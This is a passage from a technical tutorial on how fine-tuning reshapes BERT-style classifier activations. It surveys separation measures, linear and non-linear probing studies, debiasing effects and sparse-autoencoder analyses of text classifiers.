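| Not a complaint, delivery | (−1, 3) | (−4, 1) |
| Not a complaint, other topic | (−1, −3) | (−4, −1) |

The simplest description is the average distance between pairs of messages. Before fine-tuning, two messages with the same label are 6 apart, while two with different labels are 4.16 apart on average. These figures make the labels look thoroughly mixed, even though the sign of the first coordinate separates them perfectly. After fine-tuning, the averages are 2 for messages with the same label and 8.12 for messages with different labels.

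*Is One Layer Enough?* (2026), a study of models for tabular data, subtracts the average distance within classes from the average distance between classes. In the example here, fine-tuning raises this separation gap from −1.84 to 6.12. The study got a clearer signal after applying principal component analysis (PCA), which keeps only the directions with the most variance. But PCA can also discard useful information. In the example, keeping only one direction of the activations from before fine-tuning would preserve the topic and lose the label.

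Fisher's ratio compares the spread of the class averages with the spread inside the classes:

$$F=\frac{\sum_c n_c\lVert\mu_c-\mu\rVert^2}{\sum_c\sum_{i\in c}\lVert h_i-\mu_c\rVert^2}.$$

Here $\mu_c$ is the average activation of the $n_c$ texts in class $c$, and $\mu$ is the average over all texts. In the example, the ratio rises from 0.11 to 16.

Small samples inflate the ratio because class averages also differ by chance. With $K$ classes and $n$ texts, chance alone gives a ratio of about $(K-1)/(n-K)$. *When Does Subspace Direction Matter for LoRA?* (2026) reports ratios of 0.07 with 16 sentences and 0.01 with 256 for the [CLS] activations of pretrained BERT on SST-2. Chance alone would give 0.07 and 0.004, so the ratios show almost no separation by sentiment.

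A linear classifier can still find sentiment in pretrained BERT's frozen [CLS] activations. Matton and de Oliveira (2019), in *Emergent Properties of Finetuned Language Representation Models*, trained one on these activations for IMDB, another set of film reviews, and it reached 88.0%. The two results are compatible because sentiment may lie along a few of the 768 directions, while Fisher's ratio adds up the variance along all of them.

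A more specific measure is the share of variance along the direction that the head reads. If $u$ is the difference between the head's two weight rows, scaled to length 1, and $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the pooled output $p$, then

$$\text{share}=\frac{u^\top\Sigma u}{\operatorname{tr}\Sigma}.$$

If the head uses the first coordinate, its share of the variance in the example rises from 10% to 94%. If variance were equal across 768 dimensions, each direction would account for 0.13%. Pretrained BERT has no head for the task, so the analyst fits a linear classifier to its frozen vectors and uses the classifier's direction instead.

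Matton and de Oliveira's results suggest that fine-tuning concentrates variance in about as many directions as the task requires. They ran Wikipedia sentences through BERT and compared the share of variance each principal direction explained before and after fine-tuning. The share rose or held steady for one direction with IMDB (two labels), four with AG News (four topics) and 13 with DBpedia (14 categories). The averages of $K$ classes span at most $K-1$ directions, so the expected counts are 1, 3 and 13. They presented the link between the task and the number of directions as a hypothesis that they had not tested in depth.

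Distances also depend on how the analyst scales the vectors. *Towards Robust Version Identification in the Wild* (2026) studied a model that recognises different versions of a song. On one data set, fine-tuning raised the ratio of between-class to within-class distance from 2.78 to 3.23, but when the same vectors were normalised, it lowered the ratio from 3.43 to 3.21. An analyst should therefore choose the scaling in advance and report it.

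### DirectProbe: clusters and the gaps between them

Averages can hide the fact that a label occupies several separate regions. Zhou and Srikumar (2021), in *DirectProbe*, proposed a clustering method that finds such regions without training a probe:

1. Start with every text as its own cluster.
2. Take the two closest clusters with the same label, measured between their centres.
3. Merge them if the convex hull of the result, the smallest convex shape that contains all its points, does not overlap a cluster with another label. Otherwise leave them apart.
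4. Repeat until no more clusters can merge.

To check whether two clusters overlap, the program looks for a flat boundary with one cluster on each side. If the method ends with one cluster per label, a flat boundary separates each pair of labels. If it ends with more clusters than labels, at least one label is split across several clusters. The distance between two clusters is the width of the widest empty strip that separates them. In the four-message example, there are two clusters both before and after fine-tuning, but the strip widens from 2 to 8.

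In *A Closer Look at How Fine-tuning Changes BERT* (2021), Zhou and Srikumar applied the method to five BERT models, ranging from 4 to 110 million parameters, on five tasks. Two of the tasks were to label the meaning of a preposition, one by its role in the scene and the other by its function. The table shows results for the last layer of BERT-base. The accuracies come from two-layer networks trained on the frozen activations.

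| Task | Clusters, before → after | Probe accuracy, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 17 → 17 | 93.4% → 95.7% |
| Grammatical relation between two words | 46 → 46 | 89.4% → 94.8% |
| Preposition role | 46 → 46 | 74.5% → 81.1% |
| Preposition function | 40 → 40 | 87.8% → 89.6% |
| Type of question, 50 labels | 162 → 51 | 85.2% → 90.4% |

The question task is the closest to an ordinary text classifier because it was the only one that used the [CLS] activation. In that task, fine-tuning gathered scattered groups into almost one cluster per label. In the other tasks, the labels were already separable, and fine-tuning widened the gaps between them. For preposition function, each of the 40 labels ended up farther from its nearest neighbour, by 5.29 on average.

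Zhou and Srikumar found this surprising, since a model whose labels are already separable does not have to move them. But the usual training loss keeps falling as the logits grow, so wider gaps between labels still reduce it.

Fine-tuning rearranged the labels but kept much of their relative position. For each layer, the study correlated the distances between all pairs of labels before fine-tuning with the same distances afterwards. The correlation stayed above 0.5 even in the higher layers. It would have been exactly 1 if fine-tuning had only enlarged the whole arrangement uniformly.

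Separability is weak evidence when each label has few examples. In 768 dimensions, a flat boundary can separate almost any two groups totalling up to 769 points, whatever their labels. The preposition tasks had 4,282 training examples for 40 or more labels, or roughly 200 for an average pair of labels. The complaint data avoid this problem because 5,000 texts per label are far too many to separate by chance.

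Probe accuracy fell in one of the 25 combinations of model and task, going from 86.3% to 85.1% for BERT-small on preposition function. That model also had the lowest correlation between the training and test sets' arrangements of labels, at 0.44, and Zhou and Srikumar conjecture that this divergence lowered its accuracy. The evidence is weak, however, because the fall amounts to about five of the test set's 457 prepositions and the standard error of each accuracy is 1.6 points.

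Fine-tuning on one task can also push another task's labels closer together. Fine-tuning BERT-base on part-of-speech tagging, which puts all prepositions in one class, moved every preposition function label closer to its nearest neighbour. Probe accuracy for function fell from 87.8% to 83.2%. Fine-tuning on preposition role, a related task, instead raised it slightly, from 87.8% to 88.5%.

### More than one region per label

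*When Annotators Disagree, Topology Explains* (Rair, Goupil and colleagues, 2025) describes a more fragmented arrangement in an offensive-language classifier, a RoBERTa-Large model fine-tuned on tweets that had each been labelled by five people. The paper analyses the final [CLS] activations with Mapper, an algorithm that cuts the data into overlapping slices, clusters each slice, and links clusters that share texts. Each label formed several disconnected regions, although UMAP, a common method for drawing activations in two dimensions, had shown the offensive tweets as one compact cluster. Gawin used such plots to show that fine-tuning made relation types more distinct in BERT, so those plots may have hidden similar divisions.

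In at least 98% of the regions, the classifier gave at least 90% of the tweets the same label, even for tweets on which the annotators split three to two. When the annotators' majority labels were used instead, only 31.5% of the regions for those disputed tweets were that uniform, compared with 81.8% for tweets with unanimous labels. A tight, uniform region therefore shows how the classifier labels those tweets, but doesn't show that the labels are correct.

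Rair and colleagues suggest that these fragments explain why linear probes often fail. This doesn't follow for the classifier's own labels. The head is linear, so all vectors $p$ with the same predicted label lie on one side of a flat boundary, however many regions they form there. The explanation is more plausible for other properties. Mapper's regions also depend on settings such as the number of slices, so comparing models is safer than relying on absolute counts.

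### Linguistic properties after fine-tuning

The distance between labels doesn't show what happened to other information. In *On the Interplay Between Fine-tuning and Sentence-level Probing for Linguistic Knowledge*, Mosbach, Khokhlova and colleagues (2020) trained linear probes on BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT (which uses the same weights in every layer) before and after fine-tuning. The probes had to detect whether a sentence had two neighbouring words swapped, two clauses swapped, or a word replaced with one that didn't fit. The fine-tuning tasks included CoLA (judging whether a sentence is grammatical) and SST-2.

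The table gives the change in probe accuracy in percentage points, averaged over layers 7 to 12. The first figure is for the [CLS] activation and the second for the mean over tokens.

| Probe | Fine-tuned on | BERT | RoBERTa | ALBERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swapped words | CoLA | +4.7 / +1.5 | +5.4 / +1.7 | +3.4 / +0.7 |
| Swapped words | SST-2 | −4.6 / −3.2 | −7.2 / −4.9 | −5.2 / −2.7 |
| Swapped clauses | CoLA | +1.9 / +0.3 | +1.8 / 0.0 | −1.5 / −1.2 |
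| Swapped clauses | SST-2 | −1.2 / −0.9 | −0.6 / −3.8 | −2.9 / −1.5 |
| Replaced word | CoLA | +0.3 / −0.3 | +1.1 / −0.6 | −1.4 / −1.4 |
| Replaced word | SST-2 | −1.3 / −1.1 | −2.4 / −3.6 | −2.8 / −2.8 |

Mosbach and colleagues argue against concluding that CoLA taught the models about word order or that SST-2 made them forget it. The gains from CoLA were much smaller for the mean over tokens than for [CLS], and fine-tuning seldom beat averaging the pretrained model's activations, so much of the information was already in the pretrained model, outside [CLS]. In RoBERTa, the [CLS] token's attention in the last three layers also spread over more tokens after fine-tuning on CoLA, which fits the idea that fine-tuning gathered existing information in [CLS].

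A fall in a linear probe's performance shows only that the property is no longer linearly readable. The team therefore also attached the pretrained output layer for masked words to the fine-tuned models. Its predictions got worse, more so after SST-2 than after CoLA, mostly because of changes in the last layers. This confirms that the activations changed but not that they lost information, because the old output layer would also fail if fine-tuning had only rearranged that information.

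*How transfer learning impacts linguistic knowledge in deep NLP models?* (Durrani, Sajjad and Dalvi, 2021) probed individual words for properties such as part of speech. After fine-tuning, BERT kept this information intact up to layer 9 for most tasks, and the decline above that varied by task. In RoBERTa and XLNet, another pretrained transformer, the decline began around layer 5, and accuracy fell by more than 35% in RoBERTa and 70% in XLNet. Findings about which layers change in BERT therefore may not hold for related models.

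After fine-tuning, the coordinates that a probe across all layers relied on most shifted towards the lower layers in RoBERTa and XLNet, but not in BERT. Durrani and colleagues describe this as linguistic information moving to the lower layers, but "surviving in the lower layers" may be more accurate, because those layers did not gain accuracy.

The effect also depended on the task. The upper layers kept the information after fine-tuning on RTE, MRPC and STS-B, but lost more of it after SST-2, QNLI and MNLI. Durrani and colleagues suggest that the first three tasks depend more on linguistic information. However, those tasks have only a few thousand training examples each, while the other three have tens or hundreds of thousands, so the difference in the number of training steps could also produce this pattern. Fine-tuning on equal-sized samples would show which explanation is right.

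Later studies of other kinds of model also found that what a model gains or loses in fine-tuning depends on the training target. *BrainWavLM* (2025) reports that fine-tuning a speech model to predict activity across the whole cortex made meaning easier to read, but made sound harder to read in later layers. When the target was activity in the auditory cortex alone, probes for sound did better than in the other models.

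A rise in readability needs a baseline as much as a fall does. Griffiths and Musolesi (2026), in *Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models*, trained small decoders to find who did what to whom, and compared three scores: for a model with random blocks, for one with frozen pretrained blocks and for one that they fine-tuned fully. The largest model scored 26.1, 44.7 and 65.8. Pretraining therefore accounts for

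$$\frac{44.7-26.1}{65.8-26.1}\approx0.47$$

of the gain over the random model. In the smallest model the share was 0.60, because fine-tuning added less there. The word embeddings were trainable in all three conditions, so part of the share may reflect their adaptation to the task.

### Training against a shortcut can make it easier to read

Training a classifier not to rely on a shortcut can make the shortcut easier to detect in its activations. Mendelson and Belinkov (2021) found this in most of their tests in *Debiasing Methods in Natural Language Understanding Make Bias More Accessible*.

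Their main task was to judge whether one sentence follows from another. In the training data, a second sentence made up entirely of words from the first usually does follow, so models learn to answer "yes" whenever the words overlap. The debiasing methods first train a weak model that picks up the shortcut. In one of them, an example then counts in the main model's loss with weight

$$(1-p_b)^\gamma,$$

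where $p_b$ is the probability that the weak model gives the correct label. With $\gamma=2$, an example that the shortcut solves with probability 0.9 gets a weight of 0.01, while one with probability 0.3 gets 0.49. The main model therefore learns mostly from examples on which the shortcut fails.

Mendelson and Belinkov measured how easily a linear probe could read word overlap from BERT's pooled [CLS] vector. They used the compression factor from description-length probing, which is higher for properties that are easier to read. The last column of the table gives accuracy on test pairs where the words overlap but the second sentence does not follow from the first.

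| BERT trained on MNLI | Compression of word overlap | Accuracy where the shortcut fails |
|---|---|---|
| Random weights | 1.4 | |
| Pretrained only | 1.9 | |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 3.2 | 38.9% |
| Debiased, eight versions | 3.6 to 4.9 | 53.2% to 75.3% |

Ordinary fine-tuning made the shortcut easier to read. It was easier still to read in all eight debiased versions, even though they relied on it less. Raising $\gamma$ within one method also raised the compression, possibly because a model has to detect a cue to treat it differently from case to case, though the study did not test this.

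Two debiased models were exceptions on SNLI, a similar data set. They had lower compression than the ordinary model but still did better where the shortcut fails. The study also correlated compression with robustness across models for each of seven combinations of shortcut and data set. Six correlations were positive and one was negative, but each was based on only six to eight models, and none was significant at the usual 5% level. The comparison with ordinary fine-tuning is therefore better supported than the claim that more robust models always encode more of the shortcut.

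Other information did not become easier to read in the same way. After ordinary fine-tuning on MNLI, compression fell for eight of nine linguistic properties, for example from 3.05 to 2.38 for verb tense. With debiasing, compression recovered only slightly.

If the complaint classifier's developer trains against the Falcon shortcut, a Falcon probe may therefore do better afterwards even if the training succeeded. The relevant number is $D$, the average effect on the logits of swapping Comet for Falcon, which should fall towards the twins' level.

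### Erased, or only harder to read?

When a linear probe's accuracy falls, fine-tuning may have erased the information or put it in a form that the probe can't use. The four messages can illustrate both. The label is easy to read in every column after the first, but the topic is not:

| Message | Before | Shrunk | Folded | Erased |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complaint, delivery | (1, 3) | (4, 1) | (4, 1) | (4, 0) |
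| Complaint, other topic | (1, −3) | (4, −1) | (4, −1) | (4, 0) |
| Not a complaint, delivery | (−1, 3) | (−4, 1) | (−4, −1) | (−4, 0) |
| Not a complaint, other topic | (−1, −3) | (−4, −1) | (−4, 1) | (−4, 0) |

In the "shrunk" case, a new linear probe can compensate by tripling the weight on the second coordinate. *When a Conceptor Complement Becomes Gain* (2026) gives the general rule. If an invertible matrix $A$ transforms the activations, a probe with weights $A^{-\top}w$ and an adjusted offset gives exactly the scores that weights $w$ gave before. In the study's test, newly trained probes scored 0.893 both with and without such a transformation. Regularisation can still cause a small fall in score, because tripling a weight makes its penalty nine times as large.

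In the "folded" case, a message is about delivery when its two coordinates have the same sign. Logistic regression does no better than guessing, but a probe with a hidden layer can learn the rule. In the "erased" case, messages on different topics have identical activations, so no probe can tell them apart.

To distinguish between the explanations, one can therefore train a new non-linear probe on each model's activations, using the same large set of texts for both. If the probes recover the property as well from the fine-tuned model as from the pretrained one, fine-tuning only made the information harder to read linearly. The probes also need a selectivity check.

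If the non-linear probe fails too, erasure becomes more likely, but no finite set of probes can prove it. Two different texts rarely get identical activations, so "erased" in practice means that no probe tried could recover the property from a realistic amount of data. *Capability-Stratified Degradation in Ternary Language Models* (2026) shows how to make a negative result more credible by first testing the probe on artificial vectors. The probe scored 100% on vectors that contained the answer and about 25%, the chance level, on vectors that did not. On exam questions, it then scored 43.8% for the original model and 26.2% for a compressed copy. The paper concludes that the information is largely absent from the copy, but both the probe and the artificial signal were linear, so folding remains possible.

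Few of the studies of fine-tuned classifiers ran the full test. Zhou and Srikumar measured a fall from 87.8% to 83.2% for preposition function. This result is the most informative because their probe was non-linear, which makes folding alone an unlikely explanation. However, with 457 test examples, the fall is only about two standard errors, and most of the information evidently survived fine-tuning.

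The newest evidence suggests that fine-tuning changes a model's behaviour long before it erases what the model had learned. In *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained decoders on sequences from an artificial grammar, then fine-tuned them on sequences that never used some of its rules. The models soon stopped producing the deleted rules. But for orders of magnitude more steps, their activations still represented a deleted rule and an equivalent kept rule as the same, and the models could still use deleted rules in the input to predict what came next. This ability decayed only after that.

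The time until the behaviour stops is inversely proportional to the learning rate, while the time until the activations change is inversely proportional to its square. Halving the rate would double the first time and quadruple the second. Luo and colleagues saw a similar separation between the two processes in a model trained on two languages and fine-tuned on one.

Classifiers usually make only a few passes through their data at a low learning rate, so these results favour the view that early falls in probe accuracy reflect rearrangement. Mosbach and colleagues' models, for instance, went through SST-2 only once. This inference is tentative because Luo and colleagues' models kept their pretraining objective and had no new head.

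Suppose a linear probe for "about delivery" does worse on the complaint classifier's [CLS] activation at layer 12 than on pretrained BERT's. The analyst trains a non-linear probe on the same vectors, in case the information is still there but a linear probe can no longer read it. The analyst also trains probes on the other tokens' activations, which may still hold information that attention no longer moves to [CLS].

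| Non-linear probe on [CLS] | Probes on other tokens | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Recovers the topic | Either result | [CLS] still holds the topic in a form that is harder to read |
| Fails | Recover the topic | The topic no longer reaches [CLS] |
| Fails | Fail | Layer 12 has probably lost the topic, and earlier layers will show where |

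## Breaking activations into neurons and sparse features

The scores in the last two sections treat a layer's activation as a whole. An analyst can also split it into parts and find which texts each part responds to. The simplest parts are the 768 coordinates, here called neurons. A sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network trained on the activations, instead learns several thousand directions, each ideally representing one concept.

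### Ranking single neurons

The direct way to rank neurons for a label is to train a classifier on each neuron alone and compare the accuracies. Matton and de Oliveira did this for BERT's final [CLS] activation, using five-fold cross-validation on the training texts. They searched for sets of neurons greedily, because testing every set of five would have meant 2.2 trillion combinations. They kept the best single neuron, tried each of the other 767 alongside it, kept the best pair, and continued in the same way. The table gives test accuracy in per cent.

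| Data set | Pretrained: best 1 / best 5 / all | Fine-tuned: best 1 / best 5 / all |
|---|---|---|
| IMDB, 2 labels | 67.0 / 77.4 / 88.0 | 93.7 / 93.8 / 93.7 |
| AG News, 4 labels | 43.5 / 70.3 / 90.4 | 83.6 / 94.3 / 94.7 |
| DBpedia, 14 labels | 17.7 / 53.7 / 99.0 | 60.9 / 99.0 / 99.3 |

After fine-tuning on IMDB, one neuron did as well as all 768. The best AG News neuron is more surprising because it scored above 50%, the most a neuron could reach if it only separated one topic from the other three. Different ranges of its values must therefore go with different topics.

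On IMDB, 54 neurons (about 7%) each scored above 93% by themselves, so it would be a mistake to call the best one "the sentiment neuron". Single neurons were also not much better than other directions. On AG News, the five best neurons came within 0.4 points of full accuracy, while the first five principal components of Wikipedia activations, chosen without labels, came within 0.35 points. This fits the earlier finding that fine-tuning concentrates variance along a few directions. Many neurons probably line up partly with those directions.

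A probe can also select neurons while it trains. The logistic regression used earlier penalises the sum of squared weights. An L1 penalty replaces that term of the loss with $\lambda\sum_j |w_j|$.

The squared penalty pushes a weight towards zero less and less as the weight shrinks, so the weight rarely gets there. The L1 penalty pushes equally hard at any size. Suppose the prediction error alone would set a weight to $b$, and grows as $\tfrac12(w-b)^2$. With $\lambda=0.3$, the two penalties give these weights:

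| Weight without a penalty | Squared penalty | L1 penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 1.54 | 1.70 |
| 0.5 | 0.38 | 0.20 |
| 0.1 | 0.08 | 0 |

Raising $\lambda$ leaves fewer neurons, and a plot of accuracy against the number of neurons shows how many the probe needs. The selection of specific neurons is less reliable. If two neurons carry the same information, the weights (1, 0) and (0.5, 0.5) give the same predictions and the same L1 penalty, so chance variation in the sample determines which neurons are kept. It helps to repeat the selection on random subsets of the texts and report how often each neuron appears. Even a neuron that appears every time may have no effect on the label, which is why Blicharz and Grunwald went on to patch neurons in their study of AI-text detection.

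### Why one neuron responds to unrelated things

Neurons often respond to texts that have nothing in common, a property called polysemanticity. One proposed explanation is the superposition hypothesis, which holds that a network represents more features than it has coordinates. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, write it as

$$h=\sum_{j=1}^{m} a_j\,d_j,$$

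where $d_j$ is the direction of feature $j$ and $a_j$ its strength. The number of features $m$ is much larger than the number of coordinates, but on any one token almost all the strengths are zero.

Imagine a model with two coordinates that represents three topics:

| Topic | Coordinate 1 | Coordinate 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Delivery | 1 | 0 |
| Refunds | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| Packaging | −0.5 | −0.87 |

A value of −0.5 in the first coordinate could mean refunds or packaging, so this neuron has no single meaning. The topics can still be recovered by taking the dot product of the activation with each of the three directions and setting negative values to zero. For a message about refunds, the dot products are −0.5, 1 and −0.5, so only refunds remains. For a message about both delivery and refunds, the same procedure gives 0.5, 0.5 and 0, which are the right topics at half strength. If a message is about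 all three topics, the directions cancel and the activation is zero. Superposition therefore works only when few features are active at once.

A neuron can also be polysemantic without superposition. For example, in a layer with two neurons, two topics might lie along the directions (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71). The first neuron then responds to both topics, although the layer has enough neurons to represent each topic separately.

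### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder tries to learn the directions $d_j$ from the activations alone. Its encoder calculates how strongly each feature is present, and its decoder rebuilds the activation from those strengths:

$$f=\text{ReLU}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(h-b_{\text{dec}})+b_{\text{enc}}\big),\qquad \hat h=W_{\text{dec}}f+b_{\text{dec}}.$$

ReLU sets negative values to zero, as in the example. Column $j$ of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the direction that feature $j$ adds to the rebuilt activation. The classifier's own weights stay fixed while training adjusts the autoencoder to minimise

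$$\mathcal L=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big(\lVert h_i-\hat h_i\rVert^2+\lambda\sum_j f_{ij}\Big).$$

The first term encourages accurate reconstruction, and the second, an L1 penalty, encourages the use of few features. Training code usually keeps the columns of $W_{\text{dec}}$ at length 1. Otherwise, training could reduce the penalty by shrinking the strengths and lengthening the columns to compensate, without making anything sparser.

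The penalty also weakens features that belong in the sum. If a single feature should have strength 2, minimising $(2-f)^2+\lambda f$ with $\lambda=0.4$ gives 1.8. The k-sparse variant, often called TopK, drops the penalty and keeps only the $k$ largest strengths, so the analyst sets the number of active features directly. With $k=2$, the strengths 3.1, 0.4, 2.2 and 0.9 become 3.1, 0, 2.2 and 0.

Some features may stop activating on any text during training, and these "dead" features waste capacity. The usual measure of success is explained variance, which is 1 for perfect rebuilding and 0 for an autoencoder that always returns the average activation:

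$$\text{EV}=1-\frac{\sum_i\lVert h_i-\hat h_i\rVert^2}{\sum_i\lVert h_i-\bar h\rVert^2}.$$

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) can reconstruct activations well without finding the right features. Korznikov and colleagues generated artificial 100-dimensional activations from 3,200 known features, with about 20 active at a time. When some features were much more common than others, as in real text, four types of SAE each reached an explained variance of about 0.71. Three of them recovered only 7% to 9% of the true features, and TopK recovered 43%. Almost all the recovered features were among the most frequent.

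This matters for rare cues such as the planted name in the complaint classifier. Falcon occurs once in each of 100 training messages. If messages average 30 tokens, that is one token in 3,000, and an SAE might well not learn a feature for it. The analyst can train the SAE on extra copies of the messages with Falcon and Comet inserted, keeping the messages used for testing separate.

The analyst puts the rebuilt activation back into the model, runs the remaining layers, and counts how often the predicted label stays the same. For a classifier, this check is more relevant than explained variance.

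### An AG News classifier in 6,144 features

Kerrigan and colleagues trained a k-sparse autoencoder on a BERT model fine-tuned to sort AG News articles into World, Sports, Business and Sci/Tech. The autoencoder turned each token's 768 coordinates into 6,144 features, of which only 8 could be active at once. The average feature is therefore active on 0.13% of tokens.

The study ranks the 6,144 features by how the classifier labels the articles that activate them, because there are too many features to read through. An article activates a feature if at least one of its tokens does. For each feature, the program builds a confusion matrix, a table of true against predicted labels, from the articles that activate it. If a feature activates on 200 articles and the classifier labels 30 of them Business although they belong to Sci/Tech, the feature scores 15% for that error. Users can also rank features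 by all errors, or by the share of articles that the classifier assigns to one topic.

Some features near the top of such rankings will be there by chance. If the classifier is wrong on 5% of articles and every feature activates on 20 articles, a feature unrelated to errors has a 1.6% chance that at least four of its articles are misclassified. Among 6,144 such features, about 98 would reach an error rate of 20% or more. Requiring each feature to activate on a minimum number of articles and repeating the ranking on new articles would remove most of them.

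Many of the features made sense. One responded to sports statistics, and the classifier gave the articles that activated it a high probability of being Sports. Others responded to Nintendo consoles, to hostages, or to the first number in a match score. Weak activations were less consistent. One feature's strongest activations all concerned nuclear weapons, while its weaker ones covered international conflict in general. Another responded most to the Space Shuttle, but also weakly to "shuttled" in an article unrelated to space. The rankings give a weak activation on one token as much weight as a strong one, a limitation that Kerrigan and colleagues acknowledge.

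Five PhD students who work on interpretability each spent half an hour exploring the classifier with the tool. They found the rankings helpful but doubted the features. Some features had no clear meaning, and others did not respond as expected when the students typed in test sentences. One student said the tool "will be limited by the quality of the SAEs".

The display caused part of the trouble because it showed only a few words around each token. BERT's activations depend on the whole article, so pasting those words into the test box could give different results. The short excerpts also made it hard to tell whether the classifier or the article's label was wrong. Kerrigan and colleagues suggest trying other sizes and sparsity levels, and excluding padding tokens from the analysis. They also point out that the rankings show only correlation. A sports-statistics feature may accompany the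 Sports label without contributing to it.

### Medical codes

Medical coding labels hospital notes with standard codes for diagnoses and procedures, chosen from thousands. *Beyond Label Attention* (Wu, Wu and Sun, 2024) analysed PLM-ICD, a coding model built on a medical RoBERTa with 110 million parameters and trained on labelled notes. The paper's SAEs also had 6,144 features, and one version used the L1 loss above. Replacing the activations with the SAE reconstructions lowered the model's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, only from 0.262 to 0.258.

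PLM-ICD calculates an attention weight for each word and code, and the highlighted words can look unrelated to the code. In one note, the word "and" received high attention for a postoperative wound infection. Since a token's activation also carries information from the words around it, Wu and colleagues tested whether the SAE could find medical content in the activations of such words. They first linked each feature to the ten codes whose probability fell most when they removed that feature. Then they took 12,891 highlighted stop words, such as "and", and checked whether the active features were linked to the right code.

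The L1 version succeeded for 91% of the words. The baselines scored 61% with raw coordinates, 53% with principal components, 40% with independent components and 37% with random directions. The comparison may favour the SAE because the top 3.5% of features counted as active, which allows up to 215 active features for the SAE but only 27 for a method with 768 features. Each extra active feature adds another list of ten codes.

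Another test gave a weaker result. For each feature, two medical experts saw four contexts that strongly activated it and one unrelated context, and tried to pick out the unrelated one. They succeeded for 49% of features from the L1 version and 56% from a different kind of SAE, compared with 44% for random directions. With about 100 features per method, the standard error of the difference between two methods is 7 points, so neither SAE is clearly better than random directions.

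The same team's later coding model, *DILA* (Wu, Wu and Sun, 2024), did better on this test. Its SAE is part of the classifier and trains with it. The experts found the odd context for 67% and 69% of DILA's features, but for only 43% and 42% of the coordinates in PLM-ICD's attention module, a gap of more than three standard errors. However, the baseline differs from the one in the earlier study, and the result applies to a redesigned model.

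The readable features in *DILA* also exposed wrong associations, such as a link between athlete's foot and ovarian cancer. The team removed several wrong links for a code about injecting platelet inhibitors, but this barely reduced errors. False positives fell from 164 to 158, while false negatives rose from 66 to 68.

### Features trained to match the classifier's decisions

Many of the features an ordinary SAE learns are unrelated to the label. *Unveiling Decision-Making in LLMs for Text Classification* (Le Bail, Dentan and colleagues, 2025) addresses this with ClassifSAE, which trains a k-sparse autoencoder together with a small classifier that has to reproduce the model's predictions from a subset of the features. A penalty discourages any feature from activating on more than 10% of texts. For BERT-type models, the SAE receives only the [CLS] activation, so its features describe whole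 texts.

The study covers seven models and four data sets. Le Bail and colleagues fine-tuned five of the models, including BERT. For the two largest, they froze the weights and trained only a set of input vectors. Each method extracted 20 concepts. The table gives the averages for BERT.

| Method | Predictions flipped by removing a concept | Similarity of activating texts | Texts activating a concept |
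|---|---|---|---|
| Independent components | 2.5% | 0.01 | 100% |
| ConceptSHAP | 6.6% | 0.25 | 38% |
| HI-Concept | 29.7% | 0.18 | 39% |
| Ordinary k-sparse SAE | 2.0% | 0.31 | 20% |
| ClassifSAE | 9.9% | 0.45 | 10% |

ConceptSHAP and HI-Concept are earlier methods that also learn concepts from the model's predictions. HI-Concept trains its concepts to influence the output, and removing one of them changed the prediction for 29.7% of the texts that activated it. But texts that activated the same HI-Concept concept had less in common than texts that activated the same ClassifSAE concept. No method came first on both measures for BERT, which Le Bail and colleagues describe as a trade-off between causal effect and interpretability.

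The similarity measure is biased because it uses a separate sentence model to compare the texts' overall meaning. Even a feature that responded only to exclamation marks would score badly, and many shortcuts are features of this kind. ClassifSAE's features also depend partly on the predictions used to train it, so they are less independent evidence of how the classifier organises its activations.

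### AI-text detectors with readable features

*Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (Dugan, McDougall and colleagues, 2026) describes a new classifier built from SAE features. The team took features from four layers of Gemma-2-2B, a decoder with about 2 billion parameters. A language model wrote a short description of each feature, and the team kept only features whose descriptions predicted their activations well. An L1-penalised logistic regression then classified texts as human- or AI-written using each remaining feature's highest value in the document.

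The table gives F1 scores in per cent on texts like those in training and on a harder test set of unfamiliar texts. The baselines are a classifier that uses more than 930 measures of style and a fine-tuned Gemma with an ordinary classification head.

| Detector | Gemma fine-tuned? | Familiar texts | Unfamiliar texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measures of style | Not used | 77.9 | 72.0 |
| Gemma with ordinary head | Yes | 98.0 | 75.2 |
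| SAE features | Yes | 96.8 | 75.4 |
| SAE features, SAE adapted to the task's texts | No | 91.0 | 92.2 |
| SAE features, general-purpose SAE | No | 89.4 | 80.9 |

A regression on the fine-tuned Gemma's features nearly matched the model's own classification head on familiar texts, but both failed on unfamiliar ones. A regression on the original Gemma's features did much better on the unfamiliar texts. That result is little evidence about the fine-tuned detector, because it comes from a different model with a new classifier. Even for the fine-tuned model, the regression weights show which features the regression uses, and Gemma's own head may use different ones.

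The readable features were most useful for auditing the data. On a set of human and AI-written peer reviews, all the trained detectors were close to perfect. One of the most influential features responded to double colons after bold headings, which appeared in 11 human reviews and more than 54,000 GPT-4o reviews. Another responded to an opening square bracket, which appeared in 7 human reviews and more than 22,000 Llama reviews. Whoever deploys the detector has to judge whether such habits are legitimate evidence or faults in the data. In further tests, rewriting texts to remove a feature generally moved the detector's score in the expected direction.

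### SAE features compared with plain probes

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, tested SAE features against simpler methods on 113 two-label data sets. They used general-purpose SAEs and models that they had not fine-tuned, mainly Gemma-2-9B. For each data set they chose the $k$ features whose average strength differed most between the two labels:

$$\text{score}_j=\left|\frac{1}{n_1}\sum_{i:\,y_i=1}f_{ij}-\frac{1}{n_0}\sum_{i:\,y_i=0}f_{ij}\right|.$$

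They then trained an L1-penalised probe on those features. The five baselines, including logistic regression and a small neural network, used the original activations.

To keep the comparison fair, the team imagined a practitioner who tries every available method and picks the one that does best on validation data. Adding SAE probes to the options slightly lowered average test performance, and it didn't help when training examples were scarce or classes were unbalanced. In direct comparisons, SAE probes did no better than logistic regression when some labels were wrong, and often did worse when test texts differed from training texts.

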